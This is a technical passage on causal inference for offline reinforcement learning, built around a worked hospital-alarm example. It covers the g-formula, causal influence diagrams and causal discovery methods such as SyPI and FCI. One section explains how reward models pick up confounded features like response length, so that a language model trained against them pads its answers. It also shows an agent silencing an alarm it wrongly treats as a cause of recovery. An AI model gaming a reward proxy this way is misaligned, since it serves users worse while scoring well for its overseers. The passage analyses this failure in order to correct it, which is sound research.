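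A second alarm reading with independent errors adds information about severity but does not improve the policy. If the two readings agree, the policy acts as it would with one. If they disagree, the two severities are equally likely. The success rate is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as with one reading. A third reading does help, because the policy can follow the majority, which raises the success rate to 0.972.

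Adding the maintenance record of sensor faults to a policy that already sees the alarm raises the reward from 0.9 to 1. The record does not improve the reward of a policy that doesn't see the alarm.

### When the alarm's accuracy changes

Suppose the hospital replaces its sensors after the log ends, and the new alarm matches severity only 30% of the time. A policy that still follows the alarm earns 0.3, less than the 0.5 it would earn by ignoring the alarm. Evaluating the policy on the old log would still give 0.9.

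The average reward from following the alarm equals the alarm's current accuracy, so following it is better than ignoring it when that accuracy is above 0.5. If the hospital expects some wards to have the new sensors and others the old ones, following the alarm is better on average when more than a third of patients have the old sensors.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a similar trade-off in a prediction task. An object's shape determined its label, and its colour agreed with the label in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. A predictor using both features approached 99% accuracy in training and fell to 14% in the test. A predictor using shape alone stayed near 85% in both. Dropping the colour therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points where the association held and raised it by about 70 where the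 association reversed.

However, dropping a feature that does not cause the reward does not protect a policy from every change. Suppose the sensors stay the same but 80% of new patients are severe. Following the alarm still earns 0.9, because the alarm is equally accurate for severe and non-severe patients. A policy without the alarm has to give everyone the same treatment, and neither treatment looks better in the log because half of the patients there were severe. The policy will earn 0.8 or 0.2, depending on which treatment it chose. Learning from several environments can show which associations have been stable, as a later section explains.

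### When the agent can silence the alarm

The most serious error arises when an action changes the feature. Return to the original ward, where recovery is 1 − U and no treatment affects it. When the alarm sounds, the agent may silence it at a cost of 0.1 or leave it alone. In the log, nurses silenced 5% of sounding alarms at random. For 2,000 patients, the expected counts are:

| First reading | Action | Final reading | Patients | Recovered |
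|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | Silent | 1,000 | 900 |
| Sounding | Leave | Sounding | 950 | 95 |
| Sounding | Silence | Silent | 50 | 5 |

Q-iteration works backwards from the outcome. If its state contains only the current alarm reading, it first estimates the value of each final reading:

V(silent) = (900 + 5) / (1,000 + 50) = 0.862

V(sounding) = 95 / 950 = 0.1

It then values each action by its immediate cost plus the value of the reading it leads to:

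Q(sounding, silence) = −0.1 + 0.862 = 0.762

Q(sounding, leave) = 0.1

The learned policy therefore silences every alarm. But silencing does nothing for the patient, so the true values are 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.0 for silencing and 0.1 for leaving the alarm on. Q-iteration predicts that the policy will earn 0.812 per patient on average. The policy actually earns 0.45, less than the 0.5 from never silencing an alarm.

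Both estimates in the calculation are correct. Silencing does lead to a silent alarm, and patients whose alarm ends up silent do recover at a rate of 0.862. The mistake is combining them. Most alarms in the log ended up silent because the patient was mildly ill, but Q-iteration assigns the same recovery rate to a patient whose alarm someone switched off.

Including the history in the state corrects the error. The final state then records that the alarm was first sounding and is now silent, and only the 50 silenced patients match that description:

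Q(sounding then silent) = 5 / 50 = 0.1

Q(sounding, silence) = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.0

Averaging the complete outcomes logged for patients after each action would also give the right answer, because it does not use the value of a silent alarm. The estimate would be rather imprecise, since with 50 patients the standard error of the recovery rate is about 0.04.

More data of the same kind would not help a learner that sees only the current alarm. If the nurses silence a share ε of sounding alarms, the estimated value of a silent alarm is

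V(silent) = (0.9 + 0.1ε) / (1 + ε)

This falls from nearly 0.9 when silencing is rare to 0.5 when everyone does it. Even when everyone does it, silencing appears to be worth 0.4, well above the 0.1 for leaving the alarm. An agent learning online would therefore make the same mistake if its state held only the current reading. Schulte and Poupart's lemma guarantees that the agent's one-step probabilities are causal for actions, but chaining those probabilities is valid only when the state is Markov.

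### Robins's g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins solved a general form of this problem in 1986. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace his interest partly to his medical practice, where doctors keep adjusting a patient's treatment as test results arrive. Their example is a study of HIV in which patients may receive antiretroviral drugs at two times, A₁ and A₂. Between the two, doctors measure L, the patient's count of CD4 immune cells. The outcome Y is survival. Immune function, which the study does not record, affects both L and Y.

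UC Davis' *Treatment-Confounder Feedback* describes how doctors intensify treatment when a patient's CD4 count falls, and how treatment raises later counts. The analyst needs the count to explain the second treatment decision, but the count is also a result of the first.

Robins's g-formula gives the chance of survival if everyone received treatments a₁ and a₂:

P(Y = 1 under a₁, a₂) = Σ_l P(Y = 1 | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁)

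The formula averages the survival rates observed in the log for each history over the CD4 counts that the first treatment produces. It does not use the probabilities with which doctors chose the treatments. For a policy π whose second treatment depends on the count, π(a₁, l) replaces a₂. With more decisions, the formula has one more factor for each new measurement, which is the probability of that measurement given everything recorded before it.

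If the doctors based each treatment only on the recorded history, Schulte and Poupart's lemma applies, with that history as the observed variables. The survival rates observed for each history then remain valid under a new policy, so we can evaluate that policy without knowing the hidden variable.

For the policy that silences every sounding alarm, the formula gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.45

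which is its true value. The calculation uses the alarm only to predict recovery, so the g-formula can value policies correctly without telling the analyst which features are causes.

### Why dropping a non-cause can bias the effect of an action

*Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013, first presented in 1995) gives a medical example of a purely confounded feature. AIDS patients receive bactrim, a drug that prevents a lung infection called PCP, at two times. In the example, PCP does not itself affect survival because doctors can treat it effectively, but it indicates hidden immune status, which does affect survival. Doctors use PCP to choose the second dose.

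Pearl and Robins show that an analyst cannot compute the effect of a two-dose plan without a record of PCP. Immune status affects both survival and, through PCP, the second dose, so the second dose is confounded if PCP is not recorded. With PCP in the record, the g-formula estimates the plan's effect correctly. A feature that has no effect on the reward can therefore be necessary for estimating the effect of an action.

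The ward example illustrates how large these errors can be. Suppose staff toss a coin at each patient's admission to decide whether to disconnect the alarm, and a disconnected alarm always reads silent. Doctors later give a drug to 80% of patients whose alarm is sounding and 20% of those whose alarm is silent. Neither the drug nor disconnecting the alarm affects recovery.

| Alarm at admission | Drug | Recovery in the log | g-formula |
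|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | No | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Connected | Yes | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Disconnected | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disconnected | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An analyst who drops the alarm reading would conclude that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 48 percentage points among patients with a connected alarm. Comparing patients with the same reading removes this error but falsely makes disconnecting an alarm appear to harm patients. Among patients with a silent alarm, 90% recover if the alarm was connected and only 50% if it was disconnected. This happens because the reading is a collider on the path disconnection → reading ← severity → recovery, and conditioning on it opens the path.

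The g-formula avoids both errors. It uses the reading to predict recovery, then averages over the readings that follow each action at admission. That gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for a connected alarm and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a disconnected one. Richardson and Rotnitzky recount that Robins proved the standard survival analysis of the early 1980s could find a spurious effect of this kind whether or not the analyst adjusted for the intermediate measurement.

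### What the g-formula requires

Hernán and Robins's textbook, *Causal Inference* (2024), sets out the conditions:

- **Sequential exchangeability:** given the recorded history, each logged action is independent of the outcome that the patient would have under the policy.
- **Positivity:** every action that the policy might take has a nonzero probability in the log after every history that the policy might reach.
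- **Consistency:** a patient whose logged treatments match the policy has the same outcome that the policy would have produced.

In the textbook's causal graphs, sequential exchangeability holds for every policy if no arrow runs from a hidden variable to an action, even if hidden variables affect the features and the outcome. A confounded feature therefore does not by itself prevent an analyst from evaluating policies, but action confounding generally does.

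*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that work on offline reinforcement learning almost always assumes this condition, which the paper calls sequential ignorability. The textbook warns that no analysis of the log can show that the condition holds. Tennenholtz and colleagues study the case where the logging policy did use the hidden state and find that traditional evaluation methods do not apply. A later section covers what an analyst can still conclude in that case.

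In an intermediate case from the textbook, an unrecorded clinic visit affects both the first treatment and the next CD4 measurement, but not survival. An analyst can still identify the value of any fixed sequence of treatments, but not the value of a policy that reacts to that CD4 measurement, because the analyst cannot separate the first treatment's effect on the measurement from the visit's effect. Reinforcement learning nearly always produces policies that react to measurements, so it needs the stronger condition that the logged actions share no hidden cause with the outcome or with any later feature the policy uses.

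### How long the hidden cause lasts

How much history a policy needs depends on whether the hidden variable persists. Suppose first that severity is redrawn independently after the alarm sounds and before the outcome. The alarm then carries no information about recovery. Q-iteration using only the current alarm correctly assigns a value of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to silencing the alarm and 0.5 to leaving it alone. This case resembles the memoryless models of Zhang and Bareinboim.

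Now suppose severity takes a new value every hour and determines both the alarm and the reward for that hour. When the alarm is silent on its own, the probability of recovery is 0.9, but when the agent has just silenced it, the probability is 0.5. The state must therefore include the last action, but older readings add nothing.

If severity persists, every earlier reading is also evidence about it. In the ward where treatment must match severity, a policy that uses only the current alarm earns 0.9, while one that follows the majority of the last five readings earns 0.991. The full history is then the safe choice of state, but it grows with every step.

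*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) measures how much using history hurts off-policy evaluation. Its example is a health app that sends prompts to exercise. The user's mood affects the response and persists over time, but the app does not record it, so the recorded state is not Markov. The app chooses prompts based only on what it records, and the analyst knows the probability of each choice.

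Their method, partial-history importance weighting, reweights each logged outcome by how much more likely the new policy π was than the logging policy π₀ to take the last k + 1 actions:

weight at time t = ∏_{s=0}^{k} π(a_{t−s} | x_{t−s}) / π₀(a_{t−s} | x_{t−s})

The silencing example needs only one such factor. To evaluate the policy that silences every sounding alarm, we give a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 to each of the 50 patients whose alarms the nurses silenced and a weight of 0 to each of the 950 whose alarms they left on. The result is again 0.45.

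Ignoring actions more than k steps old introduces a bias, which Hu and Wager bound by 2M·exp(−k/t₀). M is a bound on the size of the average outcome, and t₀ is the mixing time, which measures how quickly the influence of the past fades. A longer history reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier, since fewer logged sequences match the new policy's actions. If a coin toss chose between two actions at each step, on average only one logged sequence in 1,024 would match a given plan of ten actions.

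Even with the best choice of k, the mean squared error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−2/(t₀ζ + 2)), where N is the number of observations, t₀ is the mixing time, and e^ζ is the largest ratio of new to old action probabilities. Hu and Wager prove that no method can achieve a better rate without further assumptions. If the logged actions were chosen by coin toss and the mixing time is ten steps, halving the error takes about 22 times as much data. When the recorded state is Markov and the log covers the states that the new policy visits well, halving the error takes twice as much data.

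Their method may still work when severity never changes, because severity can be treated as a difference between patients, each with his or her own dynamics, instead of a hidden state that has to fade. But the policies they evaluate depend only on the current observation, so the method doesn't show how to find the better policy that also uses earlier readings.

### Value of information and value of control

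Causal graphs can rule out some of these gains without any data. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for a decision and its utility, or reward. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent observes that variable before acting. An observation is "material" if deleting its arrow lowers the highest reward the agent can achieve, so materiality is the same as decision relevance. A variable has value of information if it would be material once the agent could observe it.

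Their theorem covers a graph with a single decision D and a variable X that D does not affect. X can have value of information in this graph if and only if, once an arrow from X to D is added, X is not d-separated from the rewards downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. The path alarm ← severity → recovery satisfies this condition if the agent does not observe severity. Observing severity blocks the path, so the alarm then has no value.

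"Admits" means that at least one model with this graph gives X a positive value. The ward where a drug helps everyone equally and the ward where treatment must match severity have the same graph, but the alarm is worth 0 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The criterion can therefore prove that a feature is useless to the agent, but showing that a feature is useful also requires the model's numerical values.

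By contrast, X has value of control if the agent would gain from also being able to redesign the mechanism that sets X, using only the variables that already influence X. The graph admits value of control for X if and only if a directed path from X to the reward remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the d-separation test for usefulness.

That path may run through the decision itself, as alarm → treatment → recovery does in the ward where treatment must match severity. The alarm therefore has value of control even though it has no direct effect on recovery. Making the alarm perfectly accurate would raise the reward from 0.9 to 1. Keeping it always silent or always sounding would lower the reward to 0.5, because the policy would lose its information about severity.

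Whether a feature affects the reward thus depends on the policy. Changing the alarm does not affect the patient's recovery when a coin toss chooses the treatment, but it does when the policy follows the alarm, because the treatment then changes too. Finding out whether the alarm has any effect apart from the agent's response to it requires holding the action fixed.

In every row of the next table, the alarm predicts recovery and has no effect on it with the action held fixed.

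| Ward | Gain from seeing the alarm | Further gain from redesigning it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug adds 0.1 for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment must match severity, alarm 90% accurate | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Treatment must match severity, alarm 30% accurate | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent can silence the alarm | 0 | 0 |

The alarm that is now right 30% of the time still has positive value, because a policy that learned this new accuracy would do the opposite of what the alarm indicates and earn 0.7. The policy lost reward in that ward because it followed an outdated rule.

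A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot control it. Everitt and colleagues therefore also define an instrumental control incentive, which a graph admits on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. In the silencing example, an arrow runs from the decision to the alarm but none runs from the alarm to recovery, so there is no such incentive. Q-iteration on the current alarm still silences it, because treating the alarm as a Markov state amounts to adding an arrow from the alarm to recovery.

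These criteria require a known causal graph and do not give the size of a gain, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They also apply to one decision at a time, though the paper cites related work on materiality with several decisions.

### Reward models learned from logged preferences

The same problem arises in training language models. Developers commonly fit a reward model to people's recorded choices between pairs of responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The features of a response, such as its length or vocabulary, correspond to the alarm. Unlike the ward's patients, the language model can easily change these features.

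Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe how a hidden cause can enter preference data. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, which draw responses full of jargon, and they also tend to prefer such responses. If the log does not record who is an expert, jargon will look more popular than it would be with the average user. Jargon is only partly a confounded feature, since experts may like the jargon itself.

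To measure the effect of this kind of confounding, researchers used a public dataset of human preferences, in which some prompts were meant to test how helpful a model is and others how harmless, along with synthetic labels for which response would win under the other objective. They varied how often a user's objective matched the type of prompt, from half of the time to always. When it always matched, three kinds of reward model did well on combinations of objective and prompt type seen in training but were right just under 55% of the time on the reversed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more cases where the two didn't match, and a model trained to remove information about the prompt type from its internal representation did best.

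The reward models in this experiment received the user's objective as an input, so the common cause was not hidden. The failure came from a lack of mixed cases, which violates positivity. In practice, developers rarely know a user's objective, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list this as an open problem.

Fokoué simulated a case in which the cause is hidden. User engagement raises both the quality of a response's content and its length, while the user's preference depends only on quality. The reward model is given the length and a noisy measure of quality. A linear regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero. If the measure of quality were exact, length would get no weight. Because the measure is noisy, length provides extra information about quality, just as the alarm does about unrecorded severity.

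This weight is useful for ranking responses like those in the log, because longer responses are better on average. It becomes harmful once a language model is trained to maximize the reward, because each extra unit of length then adds 0.53 to the score without making the user more satisfied. The model now has an instrumental control incentive on length, as with an alarm built into a designed reward.

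Fokoué proposes partialling length out of both the quality measure and the preference by subtracting the part of each that length predicts. In a linear model, this leaves the weight on quality unchanged and drops the term for length. The language model can no longer gain by padding, but the developer has to know beforehand that length has no effect of its own.

That assumption is doubtful for real preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two methods of removing length from reward models, balancing the training data and separating length from the rest of the score. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward but made the models worse at predicting people's choices overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

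## Can a single log tell a cause from a confounded feature?

An analyst cannot tell from the alarm and recovery columns alone whether the alarm affects recovery. The ward's table fits a model in which the alarm has no effect and another in which it has a very large one. Data from more patients would not help, because both models predict exactly the same table. An analyst can sometimes tell the two models apart by using the order of events, other recorded variables, or knowledge of how the logging policy chose its actions.

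### Two models with the same data

In the original ward, hidden severity drives both the alarm X and recovery R. Now imagine a second ward in which the alarm itself determines recovery, perhaps because the noise keeps patients awake. Severity plays no part, and E is an unrecorded disturbance that has nothing to do with the alarm:

- X ← 0 or 1, by a fair coin
- E ← 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0
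- R ← 1 − X if E = 0, and X if E = 1

| Alarm X | Recovery R | Severity causes both | Alarm causes recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

In the original ward, the alarm's effect on recovery is 0. In the second ward, the recovery rate is 0.9 when every alarm is silent and 0.1 when every alarm sounds, so the effect is 0.8. A procedure that receives only the joint distribution must give the same answer for both wards, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

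The effect could also be any value between 0 and 0.8. Suppose a randomly chosen share λ of patients respond as in the second ward and the rest as in the original. The table stays the same, and the effect is 0.8λ. Adding a column for an ineffective drug assigned by coin toss doesn't help distinguish the models, since that column is independent of the other two columns in both.

The problem also arises with variables that aren't binary. For any log of one feature and one reward, we can build a model in which the feature causes the reward and the reward has the same distribution at each value of the feature as in the log. *DRCFS* (Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with normally distributed variables. A model in which the outcome copies the feature has the same joint distribution as one in which the two are perfectly correlated noise and neither affects the other.

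### Using the feature's own past

Knowing that the alarm came before the recovery rules out an effect of recovery on the alarm, but not a hidden cause of both. A log with repeated measurements offers something more useful, which is the feature's previous value. Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing (2020) built a method on this idea, called SyPI (short for systematic path isolation), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series*. For a feature X and a reward R that follows it w steps later, SyPI tests two conditions:

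1. X_t and R_{t+w} are dependent, given the previous reward R_{t+w−1} and one suitably chosen earlier value of each other recorded series.
2. X_{t−1} and R_{t+w} are independent, given all of those variables and X_t.

If both hold, SyPI classifies the feature as a direct or indirect cause of the reward. When the feature is an unconfounded cause, its past affects the reward through the path X_{t−1} → X_t → R, and conditioning on X_t blocks that path. When a hidden variable U_t causes both the feature and the reward, the path is X_{t−1} → X_t ← U_t → R. X_t is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it makes the feature's past and the reward dependent.

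A small linear example shows the difference. Let

X_t = 0.8 X_{t−1} + U_t + E_t

R_t = U_t + F_t

where U, E and F are independent, normally distributed with variance 1, and redrawn at every step. The log contains X and R. The feature has no effect on the reward.

All that the two feature values reveal about U_t is the difference X_t − 0.8 X_{t−1}, which equals U_t + E_t. Half of its variance comes from U_t, so the best prediction of the reward is

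E[R_t | X_t, X_{t−1}] = 0.5 (X_t − 0.8 X_{t−1}) = 0.5 X_t − 0.4 X_{t−1}

The previous reward adds nothing to this prediction. X_{t−1} is uncorrelated with R_t on its own, but it gets a negative coefficient because a high reading an hour ago already accounts for a high reading now, which makes a high U_t less likely. If the feature were an unconfounded cause, say with R_t = 0.5 X_t + F_t, the coefficient of X_{t−1} would be zero. In the confounded case, its standard error with 100 time steps is about 0.09, so −0.4 is easy to tell from zero.

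The test can detect confounding here only because the feature depends on its own past values. If we replace 0.8 with a general coefficient a, the prediction becomes 0.5 X_t − 0.5a X_{t−1}. When a = 0, the coefficient on X_{t−1} is zero, both conditions hold, and SyPI reports a confounded feature as a cause.

Weak memory causes nearly as much trouble. Mastakouri and colleagues accept condition 1 if the first test's p-value is below 0.01 and condition 2 if the second test's p-value is above 0.2. With a = 0.1 and 500 time steps, the confounded feature would pass both tests about half the time.

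### When SyPI's assumptions fail

Mastakouri and colleagues prove that any series meeting both conditions is a cause (soundness). Under stronger assumptions, they also prove that every direct, unconfounded cause meets both conditions (completeness). The table shows how each of the main assumptions could fail in a log and the consequences of each failure.

| Assumption | How a log might violate it | Cost of failure |
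|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Two effects cancel | False causes possible |
| The causal graph stays the same over time | The hospital changes its protocol | False causes possible |
| Each recorded series affects its own next value | Successive readings share no memory | False causes possible |
| The reward does not affect the other series | Doctors respond to the health score used as the reward | Missed causes |
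| Hidden variables that directly affect the reward have no memory | Severity lasts for the whole stay | Missed causes |
| Each series affects the reward at one lag only | A drug works over several hours | Missed causes; a cause that SyPI finds may also be confounded |

The soundness proof for single-lag graphs uses memory in the features, although the soundness theorems do not list it as a condition. The example with a = 0 shows that the conclusion fails without it.

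The assumption about hidden variables is the hardest to meet in a hospital. Suppose the feature does affect the reward, but so does the patient's frailty V, which is unrecorded and lasts for the whole stay. SyPI conditions on the previous reward, which is a collider on the path X_{t−1} → R_{t−1} ← V → R_t. The feature's past value therefore still carries information about the current reward, so condition 2 fails and SyPI rejects a true cause. It may return no causes on such a log, so an empty result is only weak evidence that the features are confounded.

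SyPI also treats actions like any other series, and its conditioning set includes an earlier action but not the action that follows the current feature value. If physicians give an effective drug whenever the alarm sounds, SyPI can report the alarm as an indirect cause of recovery. This is correct under the logging policy, but the alarm would have no such effect under a policy that did not use it.

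Mastakouri and colleagues tested SyPI on simulated linear systems that satisfied its assumptions, with 100 random graphs per setting and up to two hidden series. They drew link strengths between series from 0.7 to 0.95 so that no link would be too weak to detect. With more than 500 samples, SyPI wrongly reported fewer than 1% of the non-causes as causes. The share of direct causes it missed ranged from 12% in small, sparse graphs to 45% in large, dense ones.

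They also compared it with three other methods on graphs with hidden series. Lasso-Granger, which selects series whose past improves the prediction of the target, wrongly reported up to 16% of non-causes as causes. PCMCI, which assumes no hidden common causes, wrongly reported up to 25% while missing about 25% of the true causes. seqICP, which relies on invariance across changing conditions, missed around 95% of the true causes.

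The test on real data used European dairy prices, with butter as the target and raw milk as its presumed cause. SyPI identified only raw milk as a cause for Ireland, and both raw milk and Edam cheese for Germany. The British data didn't include raw milk prices, so raw milk was a hidden common cause of the other prices, and SyPI correctly identified no causes. These results are encouraging given fewer than 180 observations per country, but a method that often misses causes would also tend to find none in the British data.

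Fesanghary and Gopal (2025) extended SyPI to nonlinear relationships in *Efficient Causal Discovery for Autoregressive Time Series*. They dropped the assumption that the target affects nothing else and added a pruning step to remove the false links they expected this to introduce. Their description of SyPI is more cautious than the original theorems. They call it robust to hidden variables that affect the target but no other recorded series, a description that doesn't cover variables like severity.

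In a case study of credit default swap prices for eleven financial firms, researchers first removed the influence of four market indices, because all the firms' prices moved together. They warn that any market factor left out could still produce spurious links. An analyst who must remove the common causes by hand relies more on domain knowledge than on the test.

### What Fast Causal Inference can return

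The feature's past is useful because it influences the feature but is connected to the reward differently in the two models. Other recorded variables can serve the same purpose, and the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm searches for such variables systematically. It begins with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge if it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. It then applies rules to work out the direction of the remaining edges.

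As *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) recounts, Spirtes and colleagues proved that FCI is sound with any number of hidden variables. The proof assumes faithfulness and perfect knowledge of the independences. FCI's output is a partial ancestral graph, which can describe the relation between a feature and the reward in four ways:

| Edge | Meaning |
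|---|---|
| X → R | The feature affects the reward, directly or indirectly |
| X ↔ R | A hidden variable causes both, and neither affects the other |
| X o→ R | The reward does not affect the feature, but the feature may or may not affect the reward |
| X o–o R | Undetermined in both directions |

A circle at one end of an edge means that the data fit several graphs that differ at that end, as *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2025) explains. An arrow from a feature to reward does not generally rule out a hidden cause of both. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that these graphs allow only one edge between two variables, so they do not show both relations at once.

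For a log containing only the alarm and recovery, FCI returns alarm o–o recovery. Adding the constraint that recovery comes later changes this to alarm o→ recovery. This is correct because both wards described above are still possible.

The maintenance record of sensor faults can show whether the alarm affects recovery. Suppose 30% of patients are severe, instead of half. With a working sensor, the alarm sounds for 30% of patients, and with a faulty one it sounds for 70%. Faults therefore predict the alarm. If the alarm affected recovery, we would expect faults to predict recovery too, but they do not, because recovery depends only on severity.

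FCI finds edges between fault and alarm and between alarm and recovery, but none between fault and recovery. Fault and recovery are independent without conditioning on the alarm, so FCI marks the alarm as a collider. Combined with the time order, this gives alarm ↔ recovery, which means that the two share a hidden cause and the alarm has no effect on recovery. If faults instead predicted recovery, but stopped doing so once the alarm was known, FCI would return alarm → recovery. That conditional independence would also rule out a hidden common cause of the alarm and recovery.

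In the original ward, however, where half of the patients are severe, the same record does not help FCI. A fault sets off the alarm for mild patients and silences it for severe ones. With equal numbers of each, these effects cancel, and the alarm sounds for half of the patients whether or not the sensor works. Fault and alarm therefore look independent even though the fault affects the alarm, which violates faithfulness. FCI removes the edge between them and leaves the relation between alarm and recovery undetermined.

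Several versions of FCI handle time series. According to *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), tsFCI slides a window along the series and treats each window as one sample, while SVAR-FCI allows effects within a time step and arbitrary hidden causes. Both miss many true links when each variable strongly resembles its own past, because other variables then add little to what can be predicted from that past.

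A later method, LPCMCI, reduces this problem by adding causes it has already identified to the conditioning sets. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020), which introduced the method, compares it with SVAR-FCI across different shares of hidden variables. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) reports that LPCMCI finds more of the true links but still cannot tell apart all the graphs that fit the data, and that it can reach wrong conclusions when faithfulness does not hold.

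These methods also fail when severity persists. If severity stays fixed and the alarm gives a new reading each hour, every reading is statistically dependent on every other reading and on recovery, whichever of the remaining readings we condition on, so FCI cannot remove any edges. Everything remains undetermined except the directions given by time order. Mastakouri and colleagues report that SVAR-FCI likewise finds no causal relationships when hidden causes have memory.

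### Using the known logging policy

Offline reinforcement learning often has an advantage over other observational research because the analyst may know the policy that chose the actions. The analyst can use that policy to detect a feature's effect even when conditional independence tests cannot.

Suppose half of the beds have a low battery, for reasons unrelated to the patients, and a low battery keeps the alarm silent. When the battery isn't low, the alarm matches severity with probability 0.9. Without treatment, 80% of mild patients and 40% of severe ones recover, and a drug raises both rates by 20 percentage points. The logging policy gives the drug to 80% of patients whose alarm is sounding and 20% of those whose alarm is silent. We want to know whether the alarm affects recovery other than by influencing who receives the drug.

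An effect of the battery on recovery does not show that the alarm has its own effect, because the battery affects recovery anyway, through the alarm and the drug. Comparing patients with the same alarm reading does not remove this problem, because the reading is a collider on the path battery → alarm ← severity → recovery. Comparing patients with the same treatment also opens that path, because the treatment is a descendant of the alarm. The same conditional independences hold whether or not the alarm has its own effect, so FCI returns the same graph in both cases.

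Knowing the policy lets us calculate what would have happened if a coin toss had chosen the treatment. The table gives recovery rates for two versions of the ward.

| Battery | Alarm has no effect of its own: log | Drug by coin toss | Sounding alarm lowers recovery by 0.1: log | Drug by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Low | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The log is misleading in both versions. When the alarm has no effect of its own, the battery makes a difference of 0.06. When the alarm is harmful, the difference almost disappears, because the harm nearly offsets the benefit of the extra drug treatment. When a coin toss determines drug treatment, the battery makes no difference in the first version and a difference of 0.05 in the second.

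The equality in the version with a harmless alarm is an example of a Verma constraint, named after Thomas Verma, who described such constraints with Judea Pearl in 1991. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) explain how to test it in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*. Their graph is X¹ → X² → X³ → X⁴, with a hidden variable H that affects X² and X⁴. In the ward, these are the battery, alarm, drug and recovery, and H is severity. More generally, they stand for an earlier variable z, a feature x, an action a and a reward r. The constraint is that

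Σ_x P(x | z) P(r | z, x, a)

does not depend on z. This has the same form as Robins's g-formula, with the earlier variable in place of the first treatment. For patients without the drug, the sum gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.60 with a charged battery. With a low battery, every alarm is silent and the rate is again 0.60.

Thams and colleagues resample the log instead of estimating the sum. They make it resemble data from a different policy, then apply an ordinary independence test. The weights are ratios of new to old action probabilities, as in Hu and Wager's method. In the ward, the weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a treatment decision that the logging policy rarely made and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for one that it usually made. The first weight is four times the second, so we can keep every patient with a rare decision and a random quarter of the others. This leaves 40% of the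 log, in which the drug is independent of the alarm. A standard test can then compare recovery at beds with charged and low batteries.

This simple scheme needs an upper limit on the weights. For the general case, Thams and colleagues draw m different records from n, with higher-weighted records more likely to be drawn. They prove that, in large samples, the test has the same error rate and power as it would on m records from the new policy. The weights must have a finite second moment, and m must grow more slowly than the square root of n. This limit on m discards most of the data, so a log of 10,000 patients would yield a sample of about 100. In practice, a goodness-of-fit check can often justify a larger sample.

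The analyst does not always need to know the policy in advance. If the logged actions depended only on recorded variables, the analyst can estimate the policy, and the guarantee still holds if the estimate improves fast enough. Thams and colleagues estimated the policy in binary, linear and nonlinear simulations, repeating each 500 times, and their test could distinguish the two graphs in all three. Specialised methods had more power in the binary and linear cases, but the researchers knew of no other test for the nonlinear one.

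Applying the test to a feature requires assuming that the earlier variable affects the feature, shares no hidden cause with the reward, and affects the reward only through the feature. In the simulations by Thams and colleagues, the additional arrow ran directly from X¹ to X⁴, like a battery that affects recovery directly. An arrow from the alarm to recovery also violates the constraint, so the analyst must rule out a direct effect of the battery before taking a violation as evidence that the alarm affects recovery. Every log with repeated measurements contains the feature's previous value, but this is a poor choice of earlier variable when severity persists, because severity then affects both the previous value and the reward.

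Thams and colleagues also suggest a simpler use of the known policy. A feature that influenced the logged actions may be associated with the reward for that reason alone. Reweighting the log to a policy that ignores the feature removes this source of association. This would keep SyPI from counting effects that run through the logging policy. But in the ward, the alarm would still predict recovery after reweighting, because severity affects both the alarm and recovery.

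### Why better regression does not solve the problem

Some methods are said to select causal features from a single dataset with hidden confounders. Whether they apply to the alarm depends on which variables their assumptions allow the hidden confounder to affect.

Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2020) proposed one such method in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*. For each feature X_j, it predicts both the feature and the outcome Y from all the other features, X_{−j}, and then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated:

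χ_j = E[ (Y − E[Y | X_{−j}]) (X_j − E[X_j | X_{−j}]) ]

The method selects a feature if χ_j differs significantly from zero. The formula is "orthogonal", meaning that small errors in the two predictions have little effect on the result, so the predictions can come from flexible machine learning models with many features.

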